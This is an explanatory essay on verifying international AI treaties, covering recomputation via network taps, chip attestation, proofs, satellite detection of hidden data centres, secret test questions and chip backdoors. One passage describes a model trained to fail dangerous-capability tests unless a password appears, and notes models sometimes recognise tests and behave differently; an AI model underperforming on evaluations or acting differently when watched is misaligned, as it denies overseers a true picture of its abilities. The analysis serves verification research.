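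An inspector is closer to the position of the police when deterrence is no longer possible, because the host has already cheated or will cheat whatever the risk. In the example, a visit to such a host is worth −5 if it finds the violation and −10 if it misses it. Disclosure that cuts d from 1 to 0.5 lowers the value of the visit from −5 to −7.5, with no gain in deterrence to offset the loss. North Korea was such a host in 1992, because it had already separated its undeclared plutonium. A warning about swipe samples might have produced a more honest declaration, but it might also have deprived the inspectors of their evidence.

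## Do current designs for AI verification hold up if the host knows every check?

Some current designs mostly hold up, at least on paper. If inspectors record everything that enters and leaves a data centre and later recompute a random sample, a host that has read the whole design still can't tell which records they will pick. Signed statements from AI chips are weaker, because they depend on a secret inside a chip that the host owns. Cryptographic proofs could give the strongest guarantee, but they still take too much computing for everyday use. All three methods cover only the chips that inspectors know about. Engineers are only now building the first complete systems for outsiders to attack.

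### What inspectors would check, and against whom

A company trains a large AI model by running thousands of specialised chips for months. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Running the finished model for users, called inference, takes the same kinds of chip. A treaty might limit the computing used for training, or require certain tests before a company releases a model widely.

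*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the inspector's job into four parts: confirming that the host did the computations it declared, that those computations followed the rules, that the declared data centres did nothing else, and that there are no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. A host that wants to cheat will choose whichever part is easiest to defeat, so the system is only about as strong as its weakest part.

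Baker and colleagues describe six layers of checks, each of which could in principle cover all four parts. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, taps on the network, and sensors that measure things like power use. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues expect hosts to be able to get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The checks are meant to verify only rules on large-scale computing, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for several months.

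The opponent they have in mind is a state determined to hide its violations. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assume that it may spend billions of dollars on subverting the checks and has physical access to the chips. They warn against supposing that a state couldn't use a method just because companies avoid it to save money. They want verification to make cheating many times more expensive, for example by making a prohibited training run take over 100 times as long. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, also consider agreements between rival nations, and propose a "digital perimeter" that commits the host to a record of a cluster's traffic. (A cluster is a group of chips that work together.)

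Baker and colleagues want monitoring devices to be as simple as possible, open-source and vetted by both sides, which amounts to adopting Kerckhoffs's assumption from the start.

### Recording the traffic and recomputing a sample

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, turn the digital perimeter into a detailed design. They place a gateway on the cables between the cluster and the outside world, and its specification would be fully public. The procedure has four steps:

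1. The gateway intercepts all the data going in or out. It overwrites any part of a packet's address label that a sender could choose freely, and releases packets on a fixed schedule.
2. It computes a hash of the contents and sends only the hash to the inspector. The host keeps the contents.
3. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random, and the host has to send the matching data to a secure facility.
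4. The facility checks that the data give the same hash. It then runs the declared model on the recorded requests to see whether it produces the recorded answers.

The hashes commit the host to its records before it learns which ones the inspector will pick. In the warhead comparison, a host must likewise hand over its detectors before it learns the pairing.

The gateway also avoids much of the conflict between certification and authentication, because the two sides do not have to trust the same processor. Each side brings its own processor. Passive splitters, which divide the light in an optical fibre without electronics, give each side a copy of what the other's equipment sends, so the host can check that only correct hashes reach the inspector. Both sides also contribute to the random numbers that replace the freely chosen labels, as in the cryptographic roulette wheel for choosing inspection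 dates.

The inspector's key is the choice of hashes. If a share p of the records is false and the inspector checks k of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With 3,200 checks, the inspector has a 96% chance of catching a host that falsifies one record in 1,000. The total number of records hardly matters, so a bigger data centre doesn't need more checks.

Cankaya and colleagues estimate the storage needed for a cluster of 100,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one) a second. Even if the gateway hashed every token separately, a year's hashes would fill 200 petabytes. The host would have to keep about 1,260 petabytes of data, on hard drives costing roughly €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. In practice one hash can cover many tokens, so both sides would need far less storage.

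Longer hashed passages also protect the host, because an inspector could work out a short text by hashing every plausible candidate until one matched. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a single specialised chip might recover passages of up to about seven tokens in a month, and suggest grouping at least ten tokens together. Because the design is public, the host can do this calculation itself before agreeing to the gateway.

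The main physical assumption is that data can leave only through the gateway. Someone has to watch the building for other links, such as a hidden radio transmitter, and Cankaya and colleagues leave that problem to others. Their gateway is meant to keep the results of undeclared work from leaving the cluster, but it doesn't directly prevent the work itself.

They haven't built the device yet, but they expect a demonstration version to take a small team of engineers a few months. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* puts the initial cost of taps at a data centre's outer boundary at less than 0.01% of the cost of the site. Taps between the machines inside would reveal more about undeclared work, but would probably need to be introduced in phases. Baker and colleagues say one tap between servers might receive 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte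 drive in ten seconds, so such taps would have to sample the traffic or process it immediately.

The facility that recomputes the records poses another problem because it handles users' messages and perhaps the model's weights. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspector supply and secure the computers while the host controls the surrounding room and limits what leaves it, ideally to little more than a pass or fail. This arrangement is an information barrier on the scale of a building. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* separates the powerful chips that redo the work from the small, simple devices that hash, compare and control what gets out. Only the small devices then need to be secure enough to rely on, and each needs to be trusted by only one side.

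### Why the answers need to match exactly

Recomputing an answer doesn't always reproduce it, because computers round their results. For example, a calculator that keeps only three significant digits rounds 1,004 to 1,000, so adding 4 to 1,000 twice still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s together first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. AI chips add thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the chip and its software. The same model can therefore give slightly different results on two machines and sometimes produce a different word.

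Inspectors can allow for small differences between a provider's output and that of a trusted reference copy. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) compare the tokens a provider generates with the reference copy's predictions, and try to distinguish harmless noise from errors or tampering. But a host that knows the tolerance can stay within it. For a related method, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the tolerance leaves room for about 0.1 bits of hidden information per token. At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 chips producing 400 million tokens a second at full capacity could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

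That is a worst case, in which the host controls all of the cluster's output. Still, more sampling wouldn't help, because every record would pass. This would be like taking 80 grams of plutonium from every container when the instrument can't detect such a small loss.

Exact matching would make the same leak very risky. A token from a vocabulary of about 150,000 carries at most 17 bits, so leaking a terabyte would take about 470 billion false tokens, or 1.4% of the cluster's output for one day. If inspectors recompute 3,200 records a day, they can expect to find about 44 false ones, even if the host packs the false tokens into as few records as possible. Spreading the leak over a year wouldn't help the host, because inspectors would make 365 times as many checks, each with one 365th of the chance of finding a false record.

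Smaller leaks would still be possible. If ten gigabytes leaked instead of a terabyte, the inspectors would have only about a 35% chance of finding a false record. They would need to check 32,000 records a day to raise that chance to 99%.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, finds that most of the apparent noise isn't random. He ran a range of models on NVIDIA chips with unmodified software, and repeated runs agreed to the last bit when the chip model, software, number format and division of work stayed the same. In one test, he ran a model ten times on each of seven chip models and found no variation between runs on the same chip model. Results also agreed between chips of the same generation with closely related designs, such as the H100 and H200, but not between the H100 and the older A100.

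The exception is software in which parallel units add to a shared total in whatever order they finish, which can make results vary. Cankaya found this in some routines for models with compressed weights, but it affected the results of only one model in his main tests, Kimi-K2-Thinking. For the rest, the host needs to record five things: the chip model, the exact weights, how it divided the work among chips, the software versions, and the batch size, which is the number of requests the chips process together. Only the batch size changes during use, and recording it takes one whole number per step.

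An inspector may not have the host's chips, or may not trust them. Cankaya therefore wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and imitates every rounding step of several NVIDIA chips. In a test on one of the main components of a model with four billion weights, the program correctly predicted all 71 million intermediate values he compared. It also reproduced a complete pass through the model's 36 layers on an A100 without a mismatch. On an H100 with a 100-token text, NVIDIA's software used a proprietary routine that the program didn't cover, and 37.9% of the values in one step differed. This gap disappeared at 250 tokens and above.

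Cankaya also measured what an inspector could detect by replaying work on a different chip without imitating the original chip. In the table, a value of 1 means that an undeclared change makes no more difference than switching chips does.

| What the host changed | Reading the prompt | Writing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Method of compressing the weights | 26.7 | 21.0 |
| Method of computing attention, a main step in the model | 10.5 | 5.0 |
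| Batch size | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| Number of chips sharing each calculation | 0.90 | not given |

An inspector who tolerates differences between chips would notice the wrong compression method but not the wrong batch size. The batch size helps show how much work the chips were doing. If the inspector requires an exact match, a wrong batch size usually changes the result and fails the test. Some newer software gives the same answer for every batch size, which makes exact recomputation easier but removes this evidence. Cankaya points out that a treaty could require software whose results still depend on batch size.

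Exact matching also removes the alarm threshold, which an inspector might otherwise want to keep secret. The inspector no longer has to choose between missing small violations and accusing honest hosts over rounding errors.

The amount of computing needed looks manageable. For a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, Cankaya estimates that about three server processors could recompute 3,200 sequences a day, each 6,000 tokens long. With ten times as many sequences and much longer texts, the estimate rises to about 275 processors. Both figures should probably be at least ten times higher, because imitating another chip's rounding is slow.

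These results cover inference only. Training uses more of the routines that add numbers in an unpredictable order, although fixed-order replacements exist and some leading developers already prefer them. The program also doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token and include most leading models. Cankaya expects to be able to extend the program to them, since they use the same basic operations.

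In the best-known proposal for verifying training, the host saves copies of the weights at intervals, and the inspector repeats randomly chosen stretches of training to check whether one copy leads to the next. Baker and colleagues note that this checks only approximate agreement and that a host might be able to present results it never computed, so the inspector would need further tests. A treaty that limits training would therefore rest on weaker evidence than one that limits inference.

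### Chips that sign statements about their own use

An AI chip could also report what it has loaded, which engineers call attestation. In a typical version, the manufacturer burns a secret signing key into the chip. When the chip starts, it checks that its basic software carries an approved signature. It then computes a hash of the program and model it has loaded and signs a statement containing that hash. The inspector checks the signature and compares the hash with the one the host declared.

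*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that NVIDIA's H100 already has most of these parts. Attestation also has an advantage over taps. Baker and colleagues think it could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, because the chip has direct access to its own code and data, while other devices have to infer from outside what the chip is doing.

The chip's design, its software and the format of the statements can all be public. If the signature algorithm is sound, nobody can forge a statement without the signing key. This seems to fit Kerckhoffs's principle except that nobody can change the key at will, because a key burned into a chip usually lasts as long as the chip. The key also sits for years in a building that belongs to the opponent, while the inspector can keep the random choice of records safe in their own office until it is needed.

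If the host extracts the key, it can sign anything. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a false location, where the host moves a chip but signs statements that it is still in the declared data centre. The inspector might never find out, because the forged signatures would be valid. The design therefore assumes that the chip can physically protect its key, even from a state that can examine it in a laboratory.

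Commercial attestation is easier than attestation that could resist a state with physical access to the chips. Cloud companies use it mainly to reassure customers who share their machines, and few of those customers expect a government to take the chips apart. Ansari judges that the gap between the two "remains substantial but is narrowing".

The track record of chip security gives some reason for caution. Baker and colleagues report that a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security component in 2020. They also cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities that researchers found in such Intel and AMD technologies in 2024. Some products have improved, and a vulnerability doesn't always lead to a stolen key. But manufacturers compete on speed, and better security can slow a chip or delay its release.

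Flaws in the hardware itself usually can't be repaired after manufacture. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, according to Baker and colleagues. A broken signature algorithm could also require new chips if it is built into the circuits. This makes the cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026 a particular concern for attestation.

A treaty between the United States and China would add another difficulty, because one side's companies may have designed the other side's chips. A state might suspect that the designer had kept copies of the keys or left a backdoor. If the designer's own government is the host, it could use either to forge statements.

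For these reasons, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* doesn't rely on signing keys or tamper-evident seals as the only layer of defence. Ansari argues that verification should aim to reveal tampering, as IAEA inspections do, rather than require chips that nobody can tamper with. This is more realistic, but it makes verification depend on seals and enclosures again, and Johnston and colleagues defeated every seal they studied.

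### Open-source security chips

Another proposal would move the security functions from the AI chip to a small "guarantee processor" next to it. Both chips would sit in a case that erases the secrets or disables the AI chip if someone opens it. The processor would monitor the AI chip's instructions and data and sign records of the AI chip's work. It can be much simpler and slower than the AI chip, which makes it easier to examine. Engineers could also add it to existing chips. Scher and Thiergart estimate that developing a version that reports a chip's location would take one to two years, and that mass-producing and installing it would take another year.

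Ansari reports that the designers recommend basing this processor on OpenTitan or Caliptra. These are published designs for a root of trust, the part of a computer that holds its keys and checks its software at start-up. Anyone could then examine the logic both states would rely on. The designers are confident that some version is feasible, but say early versions may have to compromise on security and that strong physical protection could take several years.

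Open hardware may attract more scrutiny than the published seals and bank processors of earlier decades did. The evidence for this is a single anecdote from an expert, who told Baker and colleagues that one hardware security laboratory does 90% of its attack testing on open-source systems because they are much easier to study and their makers are more willing to fix problems.

The states would also have to confirm that the chips they receive match the published design. Laboratories can do this by removing a chip's layers one at a time, photographing each with an electron microscope and comparing the images with the design. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, and the process destroys the chip, so examiners would test a random sample that the supplier can't predict.

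Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of ways to verify chips during design and manufacture, which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable opponent. This is their main reason for designing a gateway that doesn't need a jointly trusted chip. An open-source security chip could still add protection to such a gateway, and its failure would do less damage there than in a system that depended on it.

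Neither solution is ready. Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that those most needed for treaties are also the least mature. He cites one estimate that counting computations on the chip would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips have the feature.

### Proving a computation without repeating it

A zero-knowledge proof could show that a model produced an answer without revealing the model to anyone. The host commits to the model's weights with a hash. The inspector then picks recorded answers at random, and the host computes a proof that the committed model produces each answer from the recorded request. The inspector can check these proofs without seeing the weights or needing a shared facility to rerun the model.

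Everyone can know the proof system and the program that checks the proofs. The inspector keeps secret only which answers it chooses and, in some systems, the random questions that the host must answer as part of the proof. These proofs are sound in the strict sense that the chance of proving a false statement is negligible.

That guarantee rests on mathematical assumptions, some of which involve the elliptic curves now under suspicion. It also depends on programmers correctly translating the model into the form the proof system uses, and mistakes in this step have sometimes let false proofs pass. Cankaya adds that proofs need the computation to be exactly reproducible, so his results on rounding matter here too.

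Even a perfect proof establishes only that the committed model gives a certain answer. It doesn't show which chips produced the answer or what else they did that day, so the inspector still needs a complete record of the traffic and some way to account for the rest of the chips' time.

The main obstacle at present is the amount of computing that proofs require. Small experiments suggest that a proof takes roughly a million times as much computing as the original work. At that ratio, a host that sets aside 0.1% of its computing for proofs can prove one token in a billion. The cluster that produces 200 million tokens a second could then prove one token every five seconds, so 3,200 proofs would take about four and a half hours.

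This would be quite practical, but the estimate leaves out the text that comes before each token. The model uses stored results from all of that earlier text to write the next token, so the proof has to cover it as well. If the earlier text averages 10,000 tokens, the same 3,200 proofs would take about five years. Better methods may greatly reduce that time, and *A system overview* keeps proofs as a "plan B" in case they do.

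### Chips that aren't on the list

Recomputation, attestation and proofs all require a cluster that the inspector knows about. A secret data centre has no gateway, and its chips may never send the inspector a statement. Inspectors of warheads and nuclear material face the same problem with anything the host doesn't declare.

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could register each new chip at the factory and later check that it is where the host says it is. Inspectors can use the IAEA's sampling formula to decide how many chips to check. If a host has a million registered chips and has secretly moved 10,000, about 300 random checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

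The calculation assumes that inspectors can tell a registered chip from a substitute, and it works only for chips on the register. Factories had made millions of AI chips before anyone proposed a register, and nobody has tracked them centrally. Scher and Thiergart suggest finding them through declarations, physical inspections, sales records and intelligence, which would be slow and probably incomplete. They doubt that verification could rely heavily on searching for secret data centres, because chips are easy to hide among other computers.

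Some chips could instead require regular permission from an inspector to keep working, so a hidden cluster would soon become useless. But this again depends on hardware that can resist tampering by the host, and it gives whoever grants permission the power to switch off another state's computers.

### The first pilots

On 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools to help pace automated AI development. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two early attempts to build such tools.

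Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot recomputation system with network taps on a rack of NVIDIA H200 chips. The pilot uses DiFR to compare results, so it will test the version of recomputation that tolerates small differences. That version is a sensible place to start because it works with ordinary software, but a good result wouldn't show that the system can stop a host that knows the tolerance.

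Amodo is also working on ways to prove that a host has wiped a cluster's memory, so that it can't keep the results of undeclared work. samdorey's *Memory Wipes* describes a method in which the inspector sends enough random numbers to fill the memory and then asks for them back. The host can return them only if it has stored them all, which leaves no room for anything else. The host can know the whole procedure, and the inspector doesn't have to trust the host's hardware, because the only secret is the random numbers, which the inspector replaces every time. The physical assumptions are that the inspector knows how much memory there is and that the host can't fetch the numbers from somewhere else.

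The aim is to wipe a rack in minutes instead of hours or days. In an initial test, wiping one apparently took about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes unwiped. Keeping storage drives out of the racks might cut the time to under an hour.

Lucid Computing, a startup, is preparing a more adversarial test. Lucid's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes two servers with eight H100 chips each, inside a government-funded research institute that uses its clusters for real work. The equipment is supposed to verify where the chips are, how the institute is using them and which model is loaded on them. It combines attestation with power measurements and limits on network traffic, so that it doesn't depend on a single source of trust.

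Lucid builds and repairs the system, while the institute's red team, a group of specialists whose job is to break it, decides how to attack. Lucid doesn't see the test plan in advance. Before testing begins, the two sides agree on publication rules that require the release of negative findings, so neither can withhold an embarrassing result. This arrangement avoids the weakness Anderson saw in evaluators who work for the vendor. Lucid also aims to repair every serious vulnerability the team finds, which the people responsible for nuclear seals rarely did.

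Another target is to use the chips' power use to estimate how much computing they do, to within 10%. That would be useful for 16 chips, but in a cluster of 100,000 the host could hide the work of 10,000 chips within that error. Power measurements would therefore have to supplement a more exact check, not replace it.

The project is due to run for 18 months, and the red team has not yet reported any results. There has been little other testing. Lucid cites a progress report in which Amodo rated the underlying algorithms as well advanced but found that work on securing recomputation servers, installing taps and physically securing sites was not on track. Amodo also reported that nobody had begun red-team tests of recomputation.

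Lucid says its system is "not a treaty-grade verification stack". The system can't detect undeclared chips, and nobody has yet worked out how to scale it from two servers to 100,000 chips. The hardest part may be that inspectors would have to install many devices in the path of the data and then confirm that the host had not bypassed them.

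## What can secrecy still add to AI verification?

Recomputation and attestation check only the chips that inspectors know about, and they show what those chips computed, not what the resulting model can do. Four kinds of secret might help fill these gaps: intelligence on undeclared data centres, test questions the host hasn't seen, devices hidden in chips or their packaging, and private methods of analysing openly collected data. Any of these may leak, so an inspector who relies on one needs to know how useful it would be after a leak, whether anything could replace it, and whether the host would tolerate it.

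### Finding data centres nobody declared

A data centre must remove the heat its chips produce, and on a large site the cooling equipment is visible from space. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate how much harder detection becomes as sites shrink. They measure a site's size in H100-equivalents, the number of NVIDIA H100 chips that would do the same work. The last column of the table adds a rough calculation of how long each site would take to complete a training run of 10²⁴ arithmetic operations at 40% of its chips' top speed.

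| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Time for 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants, unusual on so small a building | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | 4 weeks |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | 10 months |

The figure of 10²⁴ comes from the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would ban larger training runs and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². The limit is low because nobody knows how much training is dangerous. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about four times the limit to train. A host could break the treaty in about a month at a site that looks like a supermarket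 from above.

Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellites reliable for detecting data centres above about 10 MW. They rely on a single open analysis by Joshua Clymer, whose classifier found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Four is a very small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better. But smaller sites are also easier to hide, because there are far more innocent buildings like them. There are perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Millions of ordinary commercial customers use about as much electricity as the smallest of these.

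Satellite pictures are better at showing inspectors where to look than what they will find there. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares pictures of sites in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis with companies' announcements, and finds that the two did not always match. It also cites Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who argued in 2024 that it is difficult to work out the number, type or power use of chips from such pictures.

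Sales records give a rough limit on how much a host could hide. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research organisation Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace all but about a million of the rest. But knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI has found the buildings that house only about 15% of the chips, though it was looking for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a host could deliberately hide a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

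The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more optimistic. It has proposed Plan A, an American-Chinese agreement to put all AI chips in data centres that both countries can audit. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by someone who helped write the plan, the group estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. It calculates that a state would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with the other 1.5%.

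About 300,000 chips make up 1.5% of the 20.2 million in Epoch AI's count. Running as one cluster, those chips could reach the draft treaty's limit in under three hours. So intelligence that is good enough for Plan A, which needs to prevent a secret project from overtaking the open ones, could be far from adequate for enforcing a ban on individual training runs. This difference in aims matters more than whether 300,000 or a million chips are missing.

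Both estimates will also go out of date. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s need about 130 MW, and that the work chips do per watt grows about 1.6 times each year. At that rate, a cluster with the same computing capacity would need only about 12 MW after five years. A host would have to get the newer chips past the inspectors, which is one reason to track chips from the factory. But better training methods reduce the computing needed for a given capability, and a host can use those methods on chips it has already hidden.

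A determined host can try to defeat each detection method separately. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, list examples such as building underground, releasing heat into a large body of water, placing a data centre inside a power plant and buying equipment through shell companies. They consider infrared imaging particularly promising for finding concealed sites because heat is difficult to mask. However, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, conclude that satellites would probably not notice the heat from a data centre on the seabed once it was running, except in shallow, calm water.

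The seabed is still a bad place to train a model. When Meta trained a version of Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour, and some repairs require someone to unplug a part and plug it back in. The host would also have to lay a power cable. Teague and colleagues estimate that only 20 to 30 ships in the world can do this, and most carry transponders that anyone can track. They think a host would be more likely to build underground or disguise its data centre as another kind of industrial site. Their work suggests that inspectors should watch for construction, because a finished site may show few signs.

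People who work at a hidden site could report it. Wasil and colleagues cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties their information leads to. Three people shared $83 million for exposing misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch, which settled the case for $415 million in 2016. A host that is hiding a data centre would try to stop its staff from contacting inspectors, so Wasil and colleagues suggest regular interviews in person. If inspectors interview many employees chosen at random, the host will also find it harder to work out who talked. But small sites, which satellites are worst at detecting, also employ fewer people who could report them.

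*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, argues that AI will make human sources more important because it will spread disinformation widely and may make electronic communications less secure. The article adds that counterintelligence services may use AI to predict where intelligence officers will act. This could make human sources harder to protect.

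The effect of a leak depends on which source of intelligence it exposes. A host can already read that satellite searches become unreliable below 10 MW, and may decide to build at 5 MW. It doesn't know whether an American or Chinese agency can find a site that small. That uncertainty is most of what secrecy adds to satellite searches, and the agency may have to end it the first time it explains an accusation. Old pictures remain useful after a leak, because a host can't undo two years of visible construction. Copies of sales records also remain useful if companies outside the host's control hold them. An exposed informant can usually no longer provide information, and others will be less willing to come forward.

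Inspectors also have less time to reach a suspected data centre than a suspected uranium workshop. Chips leave no equivalent of uranium dust, and the host can take them away in lorries. The inspectors might find an empty hall with a 10 MW power supply, which would be suspicious but wouldn't show what the host had trained there. A tip is therefore much more useful if the treaty lets inspectors visit within hours.

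Hosts would probably tolerate satellites, as the superpowers did when they promised not to interfere with each other's. The draft by Scher and colleagues would go further by accommodating states' own intelligence gathering and supporting independent American and Chinese efforts to verify compliance. No host will welcome spies inside its laboratories, whatever the treaty says, but refusing to sign won't remove them. The inspector therefore doesn't need the host's permission for this kind of secret the way it does for equipment.

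### Test questions the host hasn't seen

An agreement might also limit what models can do, for example by banning the release of any model that gives useful help with making a biological weapon. Inspectors would test each model by asking it questions. If the host knew the questions in advance, it could train the model to refuse them while still answering others just as dangerous.

Inspectors can make this harder by drawing the real questions at random from a private pool. They can still publish the subjects, the marking rules and some examples. The questions are much like a cryptographic key, because they cost little compared with a new kind of sensor, and a leak of one set doesn't expose the next.

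Secret questions can also reveal whether the host trained its model for the published ones. Suppose a model refuses 98% of the published dangerous requests but only 80% of 200 new requests of the same kind and difficulty. With 200 questions, chance would typically move the second figure by about three percentage points, so a gap of 18 points is strong evidence that the host trained its model for the published test. The comparison works even if the host knows that inspectors will make it.

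However, the inspectors may use up their questions quickly. If the model runs on the host's computers, the host can record each question, so the inspectors should treat it as public after one use. A pool of 2,000 questions would last ten months if they used 200 a month. They could reuse questions if the test ran in the kind of shared facility proposed for recomputation, with the inspectors controlling the computers. A leak that nobody notices is worse than a published test, because the inspectors would trust a result that the host had prepared.

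New questions also give less protection than new cipher keys, because old questions reveal a great deal about the next one, while old keys reveal nothing if the sender chose them at random. If a host has seen a thousand questions that all concern the same ten laboratory skills, it can have another model write 100,000 more about those skills and train on them. Inspectors may therefore overestimate the protection they get from having thousands of questions, since the questions test only about ten different things.

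This isn't always a problem. If the treaty requires a model to refuse dangerous requests, training on 100,000 varied examples may produce a model that really does, which is the treaty's aim. The problem is much more serious if the treaty bans the underlying ability, because the host then wants a low score. It could train the model to fail questions on all ten skills unless the prompt contains a password, and inspectors could write new questions for years without discovering what the model can do. Models can also sometimes recognise a test and behave differently during it.

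Inspectors could also keep the list of skills secret, but the list is a secret method, not a key. The host can infer much of it from a few rounds of questions, and there may not be many other skills that reveal the same danger. Inspectors could run a stronger check by training a copy of the model a little further to see whether the missing abilities return. They could explain this procedure to the host in full, but they would need access to the model's weights.

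Hosts would probably accept unseen questions more readily than most other secrets, because the questions don't stay secret for long. To prevent arguments about fairness, the inspectors can send the host a hash of the questions and marking rules before the test, then reveal the questions and rules afterwards. The host can then check that nobody changed them to produce a failure. Some questions may be too dangerous to reveal, so the two sides may need a few experts they both trust to review those. The host may also limit the number of questions, since a rival could use a large set of answers to help copy the model.

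### Trackers in the packaging

The United States already uses hidden devices to enforce its limits on chip exports. In August 2025, Reuters reported that American authorities had secretly placed location trackers in some shipments they thought likely to be diverted to China (published in The Citizen as *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*). Reuters cited two people with direct knowledge of the practice and five others in the supply chain who knew of it. In one 2024 case, a shipment of Dell servers with NVIDIA chips had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones inside the packaging and the servers.

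American authorities have put trackers in shipments for decades. In 1985, customs officers intercepted a crate of equipment from Hughes Aircraft at a Houston airport and put a tracker in it. Reuters couldn't determine how often the authorities had used trackers for AI chips, so we can't say how much smuggling the trackers have helped catch.

Smugglers knew about the trackers before the report appeared. Two China-based resellers said they regularly searched diverted servers for them. Another person had seen pictures and videos of resellers removing trackers. In an American criminal case, an affidavit quotes a message warning one of the defendants about trackers: "you must look for it carefully".

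An agency can easily replace a tracker, and it can choose at random which shipments to track. This random choice resembles that of containers in a nuclear store, except that the smuggler doesn't have to commit to anything first and can search the box before deciding where to send it. Random tracking still forces smugglers to search every shipment, which takes time, but a thorough search defeats the tracking.

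NVIDIA may not have been involved. A later version of the report, Nation Thailand's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025), quotes the company as saying it doesn't install secret tracking devices in its products. By then, NVIDIA was already defending itself against a more serious allegation.

### Backdoors in the chips

On 31 July 2025, China's cyberspace regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain the "backdoor" risks of its H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips* notes that the United States had allowed H20 sales to resume about two weeks earlier. In a statement quoted by TRT World (2025), the regulator said American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's chips contained mature technology for tracking and remote shutdown. It also mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported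 chips. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) explains that such a summons is not usually considered a penalty under Chinese law.

NVIDIA denied that its chips let anyone access or control them remotely. Its chief security officer argued in a blog post that August, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, that "there is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor". The post cites the Clipper chip of 1993, an American encryption chip that gave the government access through stored keys. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and users trusted it less because of the government's access. NVIDIA says it supports monitoring software if customers know about it and consent.

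NVIDIA's post was also aimed at Washington. Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* links it to the Chip Security Act, a May 2025 bill that would require manufacturers to include tracking technology and that leaves open the possibility of remote kill switches. NVIDIA wants to sell chips in both countries, so it had a commercial reason to reject backdoors. But its argument also holds for a treaty. Anyone who discovers a secret way into a chip can use it, and the manufacturer may be unable to remove it from chips already sold.

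A host also has a good chance of finding a secret circuit by buying chips, stripping them down and comparing them. If an inspecting state hid a circuit in one chip in a hundred, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including a rigged one. The sample would cost about $9 million, which is little for a state. The calculation assumes that the host's engineers would recognise the circuit, but they would have years to look and would need to find it only once.

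The discovery would damage much more than the secret check. Attestation requires the host to trust that a chip's signed statements reveal only what the treaty allows, and the inspector to trust that they are true. After finding one hidden circuit, the host could reasonably suspect every chip from the same manufacturer, and could dismiss an accurate report of cheating as a product of the backdoor. It would also have a strong reason to build its own chips in factories that inspectors don't monitor. A government that had ordered a backdoor in treaty chips couldn't claim ignorance, as UNSCOM's leaders could about the antennas allegedly hidden in their equipment.

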